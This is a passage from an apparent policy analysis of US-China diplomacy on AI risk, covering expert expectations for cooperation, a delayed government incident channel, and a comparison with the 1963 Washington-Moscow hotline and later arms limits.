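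Others expect more, though mostly later. Sisson did not foresee a breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for further cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Such a conversation could help if the two governments disagree about how great the danger is, because inspections cannot settle that disagreement. Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Bessent told an audience in New York that the need to manage new kinds of risk together will grow as the technology advances.

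McGuire is probably right about 2026. Two months after agreeing on an incident channel, one of the easiest steps they could take together, the governments still did not have it working. His argument is weaker as a forecast, because the gap it rests on may change and one serious accident could alter the view of the danger it assumes. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how slowly their messages travelled. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers.
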